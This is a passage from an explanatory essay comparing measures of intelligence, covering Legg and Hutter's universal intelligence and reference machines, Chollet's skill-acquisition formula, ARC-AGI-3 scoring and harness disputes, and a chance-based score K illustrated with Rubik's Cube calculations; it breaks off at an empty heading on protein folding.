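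Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, in most cases on 10,000 sampled programs. The random agent scored zero, as intended. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the other agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness had expected. An agent that only tracked the average reward for each action scored lowest of these. Next came three versions of Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the long-term value of actions, and the more sophisticated versions scored higher. MC-AIXI, an approximation to AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer, scored highest. In shorter trials, all the learners scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly.

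They also varied MC-AIXI's own settings. Its score rose as it did more planning. Letting it learn from a longer stretch of its history helped only up to a depth of about eight, although the margins of error were too wide to be sure of this limit.

The results show that researchers can estimate something like Υ, and that the estimate agrees with expert opinion about a few learning programs. Legg and Veness acknowledge that this doesn't show the measure is right. The sampled environments were quite strange. Almost 40% of the environment programs had ten symbols or fewer. Those with fewer than five were not very interesting, and many with 30 seemed incomprehensible to the researchers. A high score in such environments may not indicate much about how well an agent would perform in a forest or an office.

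### How the reference machine changes the scores

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Legg and Veness give the example of a machine that resembles Lisp, a programming language that handles lists easily. Environments built from lists would have short programs and therefore large weights. A machine like Prolog, a language for logical rules, would favour agents that are good at logic.

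A theorem limits these differences. Switching from one machine to another changes every Kol(μ) by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends on how long a program each machine needs to imitate the other. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can still change. In the toy case, two bits are enough to change it. Suppose that on another machine the shortest programs are 3 bits long for A, 1 for B, and 5 for both the mirror and C. The agent that always goes left now scores higher than the learner, 0.578 to 0.566.

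Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking almost completely. They construct an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has 99.9% of the total weight, so AIXI scores at most 0.001 and an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also prove that every computable policy, even doing nothing, comes close to the highest possible score on some reference machine.

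AIXI can perform badly if its starting weights come from a badly chosen machine. Leike and Hutter give it a "dogmatic" set of weights, under which any departure from a certain policy will probably lead to zero reward for ever. AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects some reward from it, so it never finds out that the danger isn't real. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do worse than tossing a coin. Such an AIXI is stupid by Krakauer's speed test, although no agent is more intelligent by the Υ of its own reference machine.

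Before this proof, Legg and Veness had claimed that very powerful agents such as AIXI would score well on any reference machine if they could first practise on sample environments. Leike and Hutter's examples have no practice stage, so they do not directly refute this claim. Legg and Veness also found that the ranking of their agents hardly changed when they varied the number of symbols or the layout of the data. But these were small changes to a single machine, and Legg and Veness said that researchers would have to try others.

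A single natural choice of machine would help. The physicist Markus Müller looked for one by giving each machine a probability based on how easily other machines can imitate it, but found that no stable set of probabilities exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate, and be imitated by, a standard machine using short programs. Leike and Hutter reply that somebody still has to choose the standard machine. Requiring short programs also offers limited protection. Leike and Hutter can produce a dogmatic AIXI that clings to its policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, using a machine that needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the standard one.

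Alexander and Hutter offer their symmetry as one property of a good machine. It narrows the choice, but adding the extra bit makes any machine symmetric, even one designed to favour chess. They also describe machines on which renaming the actions leaves an environment's complexity unchanged. Requiring this would exclude the machine on which always going left beat learning, because B and its mirror differ only in the names of the actions.

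They add that dependence on the machine could be useful, because it allows for many kinds of intelligence. Someone measuring chess ability could choose a machine on which chess has a very short program. Similarly, a machine with short programs for reaching and grasping would favour an octopus, and one with short programs for arithmetic would favour a calculator. Before using Υ to compare the two, researchers would have to agree which environments count as simple.

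## How efficiently a system acquires new skills

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its priors and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it. By this definition, a gigantic table of precomputed answers scores zero because it has all its skill from the start. Legg and Hutter were willing to call such a table intelligent if it worked in enough environments.

### How developers can buy skill

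Chollet argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance. One way is to build in knowledge. If an engineer works out the answer to an IQ question and writes it into a program, the program will answer correctly, but the engineer did the thinking. Another way is to supply data. A simple program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and copy the move from the stored situation most similar to the current one. With enough recordings, it would play that game very well but would be unable to play a different one.

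His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Players below championship level found ways to beat it reliably within days of its opening to the public. A high score at a known task, such as an expert's speed on the Rubik's Cube, is therefore weak evidence of intelligence until we know how much knowledge and practice went into it.

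### Priors, experience and generalization difficulty

Chollet separates the learner from what it learns. The learner produces a *skill program*, a fixed way of handling one task. A *task* is anything that presents situations and scores the responses, such as a game. The *curriculum* is the series of situations, responses and feedback that the learner goes through during training. After training, the learner's last skill program handles new situations without the learner's help. *Skill* is the program's average total score in this evaluation. Someone must also choose a threshold, θ, above which the task counts as solved.

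The other quantities refer to the solution, meaning the shortest program that reaches the threshold. Its length in bits is its Kolmogorov complexity, Kol(solution), which Chollet writes as H. He also uses a conditional version, Kol(a | b), which is the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b. It is close to zero if b already contains a, and close to Kol(a) if b is irrelevant to a.

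Priors, P, are the share of the solution that the learner has before training:

P = [Kol(solution) − Kol(solution | learner at the start)] / Kol(solution).

Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing a lot about cookery hardly affects P on a chess task.

Experience, E, is the relevant new information that training offers. For each step, one asks how many missing bits of the solution the new data would give a perfect learner who knew what this learner knows:

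E = Σ [Kol(solution | learner now) − Kol(solution | learner now, new data)] / Kol(solution).

Repeated data counts toward E again only if the learner failed to absorb it the first time.

Generalization difficulty, GD, measures how far the solution differs from the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training:

GD = Kol(solution | simplest perfect training program, learner at the start) / Kol(solution).

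Suppose a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1, labelled "true", this rule fails, but a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes more than a compact account of the past. His view differs somewhat from that of Legg and Hutter, whose weights favour agents that prefer simple explanations. In Chollet's measure, a task has a GD of zero and does not count as a test of intelligence if the simplest account of the training data keeps working on new data.

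Chollet combines these quantities as follows:

Intelligence = Avg { ω θ Σ p(C) × GD/(P + E) }.

The average runs over all tasks in a chosen scope. The sum runs over the curricula C that bring the learner to the threshold, and p(C) is the probability of each, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets half the credit. P, E and GD are ratios of bits, so they have no units. P and GD lie between 0 and 1, but E can be much larger. The threshold θ is measured in the task's own points. ω is the value somebody places on solving the task, and it makes points from different tasks comparable. The result is the value of the skill, adjusted for difficulty, per unit of information, where one unit is the length of the solution.

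### Ten examples or ten thousand

Suppose the solution to a new puzzle is 100 bits long, and two learners each start with 20 of those bits. Ten examples contain the other 80 bits, 8 in each. The fast learner absorbs each example at first sight and reaches the threshold after ten. The slow learner absorbs only a thousandth of an example's content each time, so it has to see every example a thousand times, or 10,000 showings in total. The number of bits it is still missing from each example falls from 8 at the first showing to almost none at the last, an average of 4. Its experience adds up to about 40,000 bits, so E is 400, compared with 0.8 for the fast learner.

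Both learners start without 80 of the 100 bits, so GD can be at most 0.8. If GD is 0.8, ω and θ are 1, and both learners always succeed, the fast learner scores 0.8/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8. The slow learner scores 0.8/(0.2 + 400), or about 0.002.

Now suppose the developers had built 95 of the 100 bits into each learner, and both still needed as many showings as before.

| Learner | P | E | GD (maximum) | Score |
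|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 20 bits built in | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Slow, 20 bits built in | 0.2 | 400 | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| Fast, 95 bits built in | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Slow, 95 bits built in | 0.95 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Either, whole solution built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast learner's score drops to a sixteenth. P + E is still 1, so the whole drop comes from GD, which falls because there is much less to generalize. The slow learner's score hardly changes, since its experience shrinks along with GD.

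Both fast learners succeed after ten examples, so an observer who only counted examples could not tell them apart. To score them, the observer would have to know how much knowledge each had built in. Nobody can calculate that exactly, and the same is true of Υ. Chollet therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks and with the same threshold. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience.

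### Why chance does not appear in the formula

Chollet's formula doesn't use a random searcher, which Krakauer's definition and K both need to set the zero point. It measures information in units of the solution's length, and people choose the tasks, thresholds and values. A learner scores zero on a task if it never reaches the threshold or if it could do the task before training.

A learner that relies on pure luck also scores close to zero, without any subtraction. If it ignored its examples and wrote 100 bits by tossing a coin, it would find the solution about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so p(C) would be negligible.

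But random trial adds nothing to a learner's experience if the learner does it in its head. A learner could study the ten examples and then test every possible program of up to 100 bits against them. It would have the same experience as the fast learner, and would get the same score if it had a good way to choose among the programs that fit. Krakauer would not call such a search intelligent. Chollet acknowledges that his formula leaves out computation, time, energy and risk, and suggests that others could add terms for them. He concentrated on information because he thought this would be most useful to researchers at the time.

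He also denies that he has found the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. The doubt seems right, at least if inventing a fast search counts as intelligent.

### Why Chollet tests for human knowledge

Because priors are hard to measure, Chollet wants a test to hold them constant by limiting them to the knowledge people are born with. A machine that started with less would be at a disadvantage on human tasks, and one that started with more could succeed because of knowledge its developers had built in.

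His list comes from the theory of Core Knowledge in developmental psychology, which holds that people are born expecting objects to hold together, to go on existing and to affect each other only by contact. They also expect agents to pursue goals efficiently, and have a basic sense of small numbers and of geometry, such as whether something is inside or outside. A fair test should require no other knowledge, which rules out words, arrows and pictures of cats.

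Chollet accepts that a test built on human knowledge is not species-neutral, but argues that a human frame of reference is necessary. Any measure has to specify a range of tasks, and people can so far only assess the tasks that matter to them. He adds that Core Knowledge is ancient and that other species, particularly primates, share much of it, because evolution adds information to genes too slowly for humans to have acquired much innate knowledge of their own.

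This reply works better for chimpanzees than for octopuses. Chollet observes that people don't see octopus camouflage as intelligent because it is so unlike anything they do. A test built on human priors, like those Chollet has built from his definition, would miss it for the same reason. The definition itself is neutral between species. Its formula doesn't mention any species, so someone who knew what octopuses are born knowing could apply it to them by choosing suitable tasks and values.

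### From puzzles to games

Chollet's first test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles. Each shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape slides until it touches a blue one. The test-taker gets three attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 puzzles secret so that developers could not prepare for them.

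ARC counts the puzzles solved instead of calculating the formula. It keeps experience small by giving only a few examples and assumes that everyone has the same priors. Chollet listed its weaknesses, including that he had no measure of each puzzle's generalization difficulty and no evidence that a good score predicted success at anything else. He thought a better test would let people and machines ask for more examples and score them by how much feedback they needed.

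The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles through a brute-force search of combinations of handwritten operations. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests and released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The foundation defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 was scoring 97.5% on the original puzzles and 90.4% on the harder ones, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports.

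The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from developers training models on similar puzzles, perhaps unintentionally. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a model can generate millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's number-to-colour mapping, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the mapping.

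### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring rule

In March 2026 the foundation replaced puzzles with games in ARC-AGI-3. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the aim. There are 135 games, 110 of them private. Each has several levels, and later levels combine earlier discoveries in harder ways. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. If so, the games were probably too similar.

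To set a minimum difficulty, the designers made it a rule to reject any level that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they tolerated lucky wins on the easy first levels. In one game, for example, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

The scale is based on human performance. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for inclusion only if at least two finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games rests on this threshold, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them.

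The score compares numbers of actions. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by how many actions they took and picks the one in the middle, or the slower of the middle two if the number is even. If this person took h actions and the machine takes a,

level score = min(1.15, h/a)².

A machine that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1%. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The formula allows a level score of up to 132% (1.15² = 1.32), although the explanation in *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum as 115%.

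Later levels count for more, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. If a game has five levels with a human baseline of 20 actions each, a machine that finishes the first three in 20, 40 and 40 actions and fails the fourth has level scores of 100%, 25% and 25%. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so this machine could have scored at most 6/15, or 40%, however few actions it used. The foundation stops a machine that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, when finishing would score only 4% for that level. The overall score is the average over all games.

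Only moves in the game count as actions. As in Chollet's formula, thinking and internal tool calls don't count. The foundation uses actions as a single stand-in for data, time, computation and risk. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it hoped to make the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

If cost means the number of actions, the logarithm of h/a is roughly the machine's K minus the person's. The ARC-AGI-3 score therefore compares a machine with people but doesn't measure how far either is above chance.

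A score measured against people also depends on which people set the baseline. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April the foundation switched to the middle player and listed the same model at 0.50%. Close to half the people who finish a level still take more actions than the baseline, so a typical finisher would not average 100%.

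### Why one model has two scores

Machines improved quickly. In a 2025 preview competition, the best entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games by trying as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination by chance. General-purpose models at first scored far lower on the full test.

| Model and date (2026) | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March release | Standard | 0.50% |
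| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Provider's | 99.9% |

In late October, EconoTimes (2026) still gave the last two figures.

The difference between them comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with these features Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score on the standard harness at maximum effort.

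OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its record had tripled the model's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gave the new score as 38.3%. Chollet replied that general settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test, but that a harness containing knowledge of the test is unfair.

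His distinction fits his formula. A harness written for particular games adds to P because it contains part of their solutions, which a better memory does not. With one such harness, from researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

In Chollet's framework, a learner includes whatever produces its skill programs, its current state, and the way it updates that state. The standard harness throws away part of the state after every move, so the 62.7% and the 99.9% are scores for two different learners that use the same model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the standard harness on the grounds that it treats all companies' models alike and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. These are good reasons to use it for ranking models, but it is less suitable for comparing a model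 with people, since the people tested could remember their own reasoning.

Astra, run with the provider's harness and maximum reasoning effort, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that the leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game functions, although it had expected machines to need many more actions even once they could finish the games. Apart from brute-force methods, much of the difference between machines may therefore lie in whether they understand a game at all, which a count of finished levels would also show. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that matching human efficiency does not show that a model formed the same ideas or revised the same hypotheses as a person.

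### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance but does not claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, unlike most of what people learn to do. This is consistent with Chollet's view that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks. The foundation had also said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

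The formula also gives a reason for caution, because ARC-AGI-3 measures the experience a model gets during a game but not what it learned beforehand. Developers have known the format since 2025 and could have trained their models on thousands of similar games. Such training would help less on the private games, which differ from the public ones, but it could still help. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. An observer who sees a model master a new game in a few moves can't tell, without knowing its priors, whether it resembles the fast learner with 20 bits built in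 or the one with 95.

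## What counts as chance, and what counts as cost

K needs no human standard, unlike the ARC-AGI-3 score, but someone still has to decide which moves the random walk may make, what each move costs and how to count attempts that never succeed. The Rubik's Cube is a good example of how much these decisions matter, because its positions and shortest solutions are well known. Chis-Ciure and Levin do not apply K to the cube, so the values of K below are original calculations, not published results.

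### K on a large cube and a small one

A random walk takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ turns to solve a scrambled cube. A beginner might take 150, a realistic figure because the methods taught in booklets around 1980 took about 140 quarter turns at worst, according to *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric*. The smaller 2×2×2 cube has 3,674,160 positions. Each can be solved in 11 turns or fewer, according to Quan, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Solving Small Rubik's Cubes as Slowly as Possible*.

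| Solver | Turns | K | K divided by the best possible K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3×3, beginner | 150 | 17.5 | 0.95 |
| 3×3×3, expert | 60 | 17.9 | 0.97 |
| 3×3×3, shortest solution of the hardest position | 20 | 18.3 | 1 |
| 2×2×2, beginner | 82 | 4.7 | 0.84 |
| 2×2×2, shortest solution of the hardest position | 11 | 5.5 | 1 |

On the large cube, the difference in K between a beginner and a perfect solver is 0.9 units out of 18. Between January 1981 and January 2006, mathematicians lowered the number of quarter turns known to be enough to solve any position from about 140 to 38, which would add less than 0.6 to K. A later proof lowered the number to 26, which adds less than 0.2.

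The beginner on the large cube also scores 12 units more than anyone could on the small one, although Chis-Ciure and Levin call K "automatically normalized for task difficulty". The random walk's cost is about 12 trillion times as high on the large cube, while the perfect solver's cost less than doubles, so most of K reflects the number of positions.

A problem can have many positions and still be easy. This counts against a possible defence of K, that solving the large cube deserves a higher score because the large cube is harder. Suppose a child has to turn on a row of 65 lamps, each with its own switch. The lamps have 2⁶⁵, or 3.7 × 10¹⁹, possible combinations, nearly as many as the cube has positions. If half the lamps are off at the start, the child needs about 32 flicks and gets a K of 18.1, more than the expert on the cube.

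One possible repair is to divide K by the highest possible K for the same problem. A perfect solver then scores 1 on both cubes, and the driver with the map scores 1 on a ring road of any size. For imperfect solvers, the size of the problem still affects the score. Both beginners in the table take about 7.5 times as many turns as the perfect solver, but one scores 0.95 and the other 0.84, because the same shortfall in K is a smaller share of 18 than of 5.5. Subtracting K from the highest possible K gives both beginners 0.9, but this cancels out the random walk and measures only how many times longer than necessary the solver took.

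Neither method helps with the lamps, where the child gets a perfect score. Both also require knowing the best possible cost. Finding it for the hardest positions of the standard cube took decades of computer time. For cubes of any size, Quan and colleagues point out that finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, so no known method stays practical as the cube grows. Neither method can be applied to a flatworm adapting to barium, because nobody knows the quickest way for it to do so.

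### Different kinds of blind search

The random walk has no memory, but a little memory would make almost no difference on the cube. Never turning the same face twice in a row would save the walk less than a tenth of its turns and lower every other solver's K by about 0.03.

A blind searcher with perfect memory could draw positions at random without repeating any. It would find the solution after going through half the positions on average, which would lower everyone's K by 0.3. But nobody can jump from one position of a real cube to another. Getting from each position to the next one drawn would usually take about 18 turns, so this search would need about nine times as many turns as the random walk. Using it as the baseline would raise everyone's K by almost 1.

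A blind search can also avoid repetition without any jumps. In *A Hamiltonian circuit for Rubik's Cube*, Bruce Norskog, writing as cuBer Bruce, described a fixed sequence of quarter turns that takes the cube through all 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 positions without repeating one, after which one more turn brings it back to the start. Norskog began with a circuit through the positions that turning two faces can produce. He then joined copies of it into larger circuits as he added a third, a fourth and a fifth face, and never needed to turn the sixth.

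Someone who followed this sequence from any scrambled position would eventually solve the cube. On average this would take half the circuit, about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ turns, so K would be 0.3. The sequence passes Krakauer's speed test. It also fits the definition he gave Nautilus, a set of rules that guarantees a solution within a certain number of steps, because he set no limit on that number. By his data test, however, it is stupid, because until the cube is solved, no information about its position would change the next turn.

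On the cube, these baselines differ by at most about one unit, which is small compared with 18. The choice of baseline matters much more on the ring road, where the counterpart of Norskog's circuit is a driver who keeps going clockwise until the address appears. The table gives the average number of moves over all possible addresses.

| Junctions | Random walk | Clockwise | With a map | K against random walk | K against clockwise |
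|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 6,700 | 100 | 50 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The score against the clockwise driver stays at about 0.3 when the road gets ten times as long. Unlike the random walk, the clockwise driver never revisits junctions, so a longer road slows this driver and the one with the map equally. A better baseline achieves the normalization that Chis-Ciure and Levin wanted in this case, but would not for the cube.

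An expert can also score about zero on this scale, so a K of zero does not prove ignorance. Quan and colleagues proved that, from any start, solving the 2×2×2 cube without ever repeating a position can take at least 3,674,158 quarter turns. A random walk takes about as long, so a solver who took this route would have a K close to 0, even though planning it requires a very thorough understanding of the puzzle. A solver who never repeats a position eventually runs out of wrong ones, so only a solver who returns to old positions can do much worse than chance and count as stupid by the speed test.

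### Attempts that never succeed

Since K uses average costs, even a very rare failure can ruin a score. Suppose a program solves every position of the cube in 20 turns or fewer, except for one position where a bug makes it turn the same face forever. It will meet this position only about once in 43 quintillion scrambles, but that is enough to make its expected cost infinite and its K lower than that of random turning. K is undefined if the possible starts include a cube that no sequence of turns can solve, such as one with a forcibly twisted corner, because the random walk's expected cost is then infinite too.

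Using medians instead of averages would prevent this. If a solver needs 60 turns for 99 scrambles in 100 and never finishes the other, the solver's median is 60 turns. The random walk's median is about 3 × 10¹⁹, somewhat less than its average, so K is 17.7. But a solver who fails 49 times in 100 would also get 17.7, while one who fails 51 times would get minus infinity.

Cube competitions use a compromise in which each competitor solves five cubes and officials drop the fastest and slowest times before taking the average. When Xuanyi Geng set a record average in April 2026, his times were 3.79, 4.33, 3.61, 3.74 and 2.80 seconds, according to NDTV's *Chinese Boy Solves 3x3x3 Cube In Seconds, Sets New World Record* (2026). Without the 4.33 and the 2.80, the average is 3.71. A failed attempt counts as the slowest, so a competitor still gets an average after one failure but not after two.

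Another option is to limit the length of each attempt and count every failure as if it had taken the full limit. With a limit of 10,000 turns, the solver who fails once in 100 attempts averages about 159 turns. The random walk practically never finishes in time, so it averages 10,000, and K is only 1.8. If the limit is a million turns, K is 2.0. For a solver who never fails, K is 2.2 with the first limit and 4.2 with the second. K then depends on the chosen limit instead of the number of positions the cube has.

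Dividing all the turns by the number of successes works better. Suppose the solver gives up after 1,000 turns and takes a fresh cube. A hundred scrambles with one failure then take 99 × 60 + 1,000 = 6,940 turns, or about 70 for each solved cube. A random walk that gives up at the same point still needs about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ turns for each success, so K is 17.8. Failures now lower the score without ruining it. This rule suits puzzles, where the solver can always try another scramble, but it doesn't suit flatworms in barium, because one that dies cannot try again.

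### Turns, seconds and energy

Even the number of turns depends on whether a half turn counts as one turn or as two quarter turns. If it counts as two, the hardest positions of the standard cube need 26 turns instead of 20, and those of the 2×2×2 cube need 14 instead of 11. Quan and colleagues prefer to count quarter turns because the cube passes through an intermediate position during a half turn. For a perfect solver, the change lowers K by only 0.1.

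Ranking solvers by seconds can give a different order. Geng also holds the human record for a single solve, 2.51 seconds, set on 6 October 2026, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to solve a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube*. The fastest robot, Mitsubishi Electric's TOKUFASTbot Ver. 2, takes 0.081 seconds, as Libero's *Più veloce di un battito di ciglia* (2026) reports. It can make a quarter turn in 0.004 seconds, so 0.081 seconds is enough for about 20 in a row. An optimal program uses the fewest possible turns, but if a person carries out its 20 turns at one turn a second, the solve takes 20 seconds, much longer than Geng or the robot needs.

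The quickest solution for a robot is also not necessarily the one with the fewest turns. Students at Purdue University held the previous robot record of 0.103 seconds. Purdue University's *Purdue ECE students shatter Guinness World Record for fastest puzzle cube-solving robot* (2025) reports that they wrote solving algorithms "optimized for execution time". A robot with a motor on every face can turn opposite faces at the same time, so a solution with more turns may take less time.

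The ranking of human solvers also depends on the unit. cuberoot.me's *3x3 Speedcubing* lists the record solves with turn counts that enthusiasts have reconstructed. In 2018 Yusheng Du solved the cube in 3.47 seconds with 27 turns. In 2025 Yiheng Wang took 3.08 seconds and 45 turns. Du has the higher K in turns, 18.2 against 18.0. Calculating K in seconds requires an assumption about how fast the random walk turns the cube. If it makes one turn a second in every comparison, Wang has the higher K, 19.15 against 19.10, and the robot scores 20.7.

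Chis-Ciure and Levin would not allow this common speed, because they require the random walk to have the same moves, at the same costs, as the agent it is compared with. A random walk with Wang's hands makes nearly 15 turns a second, and one with the robot's motors makes up to 250. Turning speed then cancels out, so Du is ahead again and the robot's advantage almost disappears. This seems the better rule for measuring intelligence, because otherwise a stronger motor would make the robot count as more intelligent. The rule still covers the athletes Krakauer wants to include, since they beat random movement by the same muscles.

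K in seconds also depends on when we start the clock. Competitors may inspect the cube for up to 15 seconds before the official time starts. If Geng used all 15, counting them makes his record solve 17.5 seconds instead of 2.5 and lowers his K by 0.8. That is almost as large as the gap between the beginner and the perfect solver when K is measured in turns.

The choice of starting point matters even more for energy. A resting human body uses up to about 100 watts, so Geng used no more than about 250 joules in his 2.51 seconds. To use less than that, the robot would have to draw under 3.1 kilowatts, including its cameras and controllers. Counting 15 seconds of inspection raises Geng's total to about 1,750 joules, and the robot could then draw up to 22 kilowatts. If an optimal program searches for a minute on a 100-watt computer, it uses 6,000 joules before the first turn. The program would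 then rank first by number of turns but last by energy, and the robot would rank first by time.

### Scores with two fixed points

Many researchers already use scores that start from chance but also have a second fixed point, or anchor. The usual formula is

(agent − random)/(reference − random).

Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness has this form, and a score of 1 means the agent matches its own full ability. The reference for a score of 1 could instead be a person's performance or the best possible result.

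Showing how large an improvement over chance is takes a second anchor, the best possible score, which is set to 1 while chance is set to 0. In the toy case with four environments, where chance scored 0.281 and the best possible agent 0.436, a universal intelligence of 0.3 becomes 0.12 on this scale, and the learner's 0.400 becomes 0.77. Multiplying all rewards by ten, or adding 100 to each total, would not change these results. The second anchor thus supplies a unit, so scores from problems that use different points can be averaged.

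Researchers at DeepMind used such a scale in 2015, when they compared a learning program with a professional games tester on 49 Atari video games. In Breakout, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and the program 401.2. The program's normalized score was (401.2 − 1.7)/(31.8 − 1.7), or 1,327% of the tester's. In Video Pinball, random play earned 16,257 points, the tester 17,298 and the program 42,684, which gives 2,539%. The program's normalized score was higher in Video Pinball, even though it had only 2.5 times as many points as the tester there, compared with about 13 times as many in Breakout. The tester barely beat random play in Video Pinball, so the program's gain over random play was divided by a comparatively small number, and one poor reference score like this can dominate an average over many games.

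Psychologists use the same formula to measure how well two observers agree. The statistic, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the observers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two zoologists watch 100 film clips of a rat and classify each as "exploring" or "resting". Both choose "exploring" for 90 clips, and they agree on 92. If each had given out the same labels at random, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so κ is 0.56. If chance instead meant tossing a coin for each clip, they would have agreed on half, and the result would be 0.84. Kappa uses the observers' own habits as the baseline because two people who nearly always say "exploring" will agree often without looking closely.

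On the cube, applying the formula directly to the number of turns would be useless. The beginner takes 130 more turns than the perfect solver, but the random walk takes 4.3 × 10¹⁹ more, so the beginner would score 0.999999999999999997. Applying the formula to the logarithms of the turn counts gives 0.95, the same as dividing K by the best possible K. The two-anchor formula therefore requires choosing a scale as well as anchors. When the reference is human, as it also is in ARC-AGI-3, the score is no longer species-neutral.

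### The case for making the choices public

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge much of this. They write that K is only as good as its random baseline and that an unfairly slow baseline would make an organism look too intelligent. In their view, the virtue of K is "forcing such commitments into the open". Anyone who calculates K, unlike someone who merely calls an amoeba clever, has to state the possible positions, the moves and the costs, and others can then change them and see how the result changes. This is a good reply, because a critic can recalculate the score of their own flatworm under other assumptions about which combinations of genes would work.

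But publishing a choice does not justify it. Chis-Ciure and Levin give the example of a small piece of brain cortex with 10,000 neurons and a million connections. They ask whether a random walk should change the connections' strengths, the neurons' firing rates or whole sequences of signals. Each choice, they say, changes K by adding a constant, but that constant can be enormous. If every connection could only be strong or weak, there would be about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ combinations, whereas if every neuron could only be active or silent, there would be about 10³⁰¹⁰. If the goal were a single combination, K could differ by almost 300,000 between these two choices.

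A constant this large makes a comparison between a cortex and an amoeba meaningless unless there is a reason to prefer one description of each. Researchers who publish a value of K could at least recalculate it with another defensible baseline and another unit of cost, and report both results.

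## Whether beating chance is enough for intelligence

Even if everyone agreed on the baseline and the costs, some things that nobody calls intelligent would have a high K. Suppose rain falls on a ridge one kilometre from a river. If each step is one metre, water flowing straight downhill reaches the river in 1,000 steps. A drop that moved uphill or downhill at random, and turned back whenever it reached the ridge, would take 1,000², or a million, steps on average. Water therefore has a K of 3, higher than the roughly 2 that Chis-Ciure and Levin give for their amoeba, and it also passes Krakauer's speed test.

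### Why proteins fold so quickly

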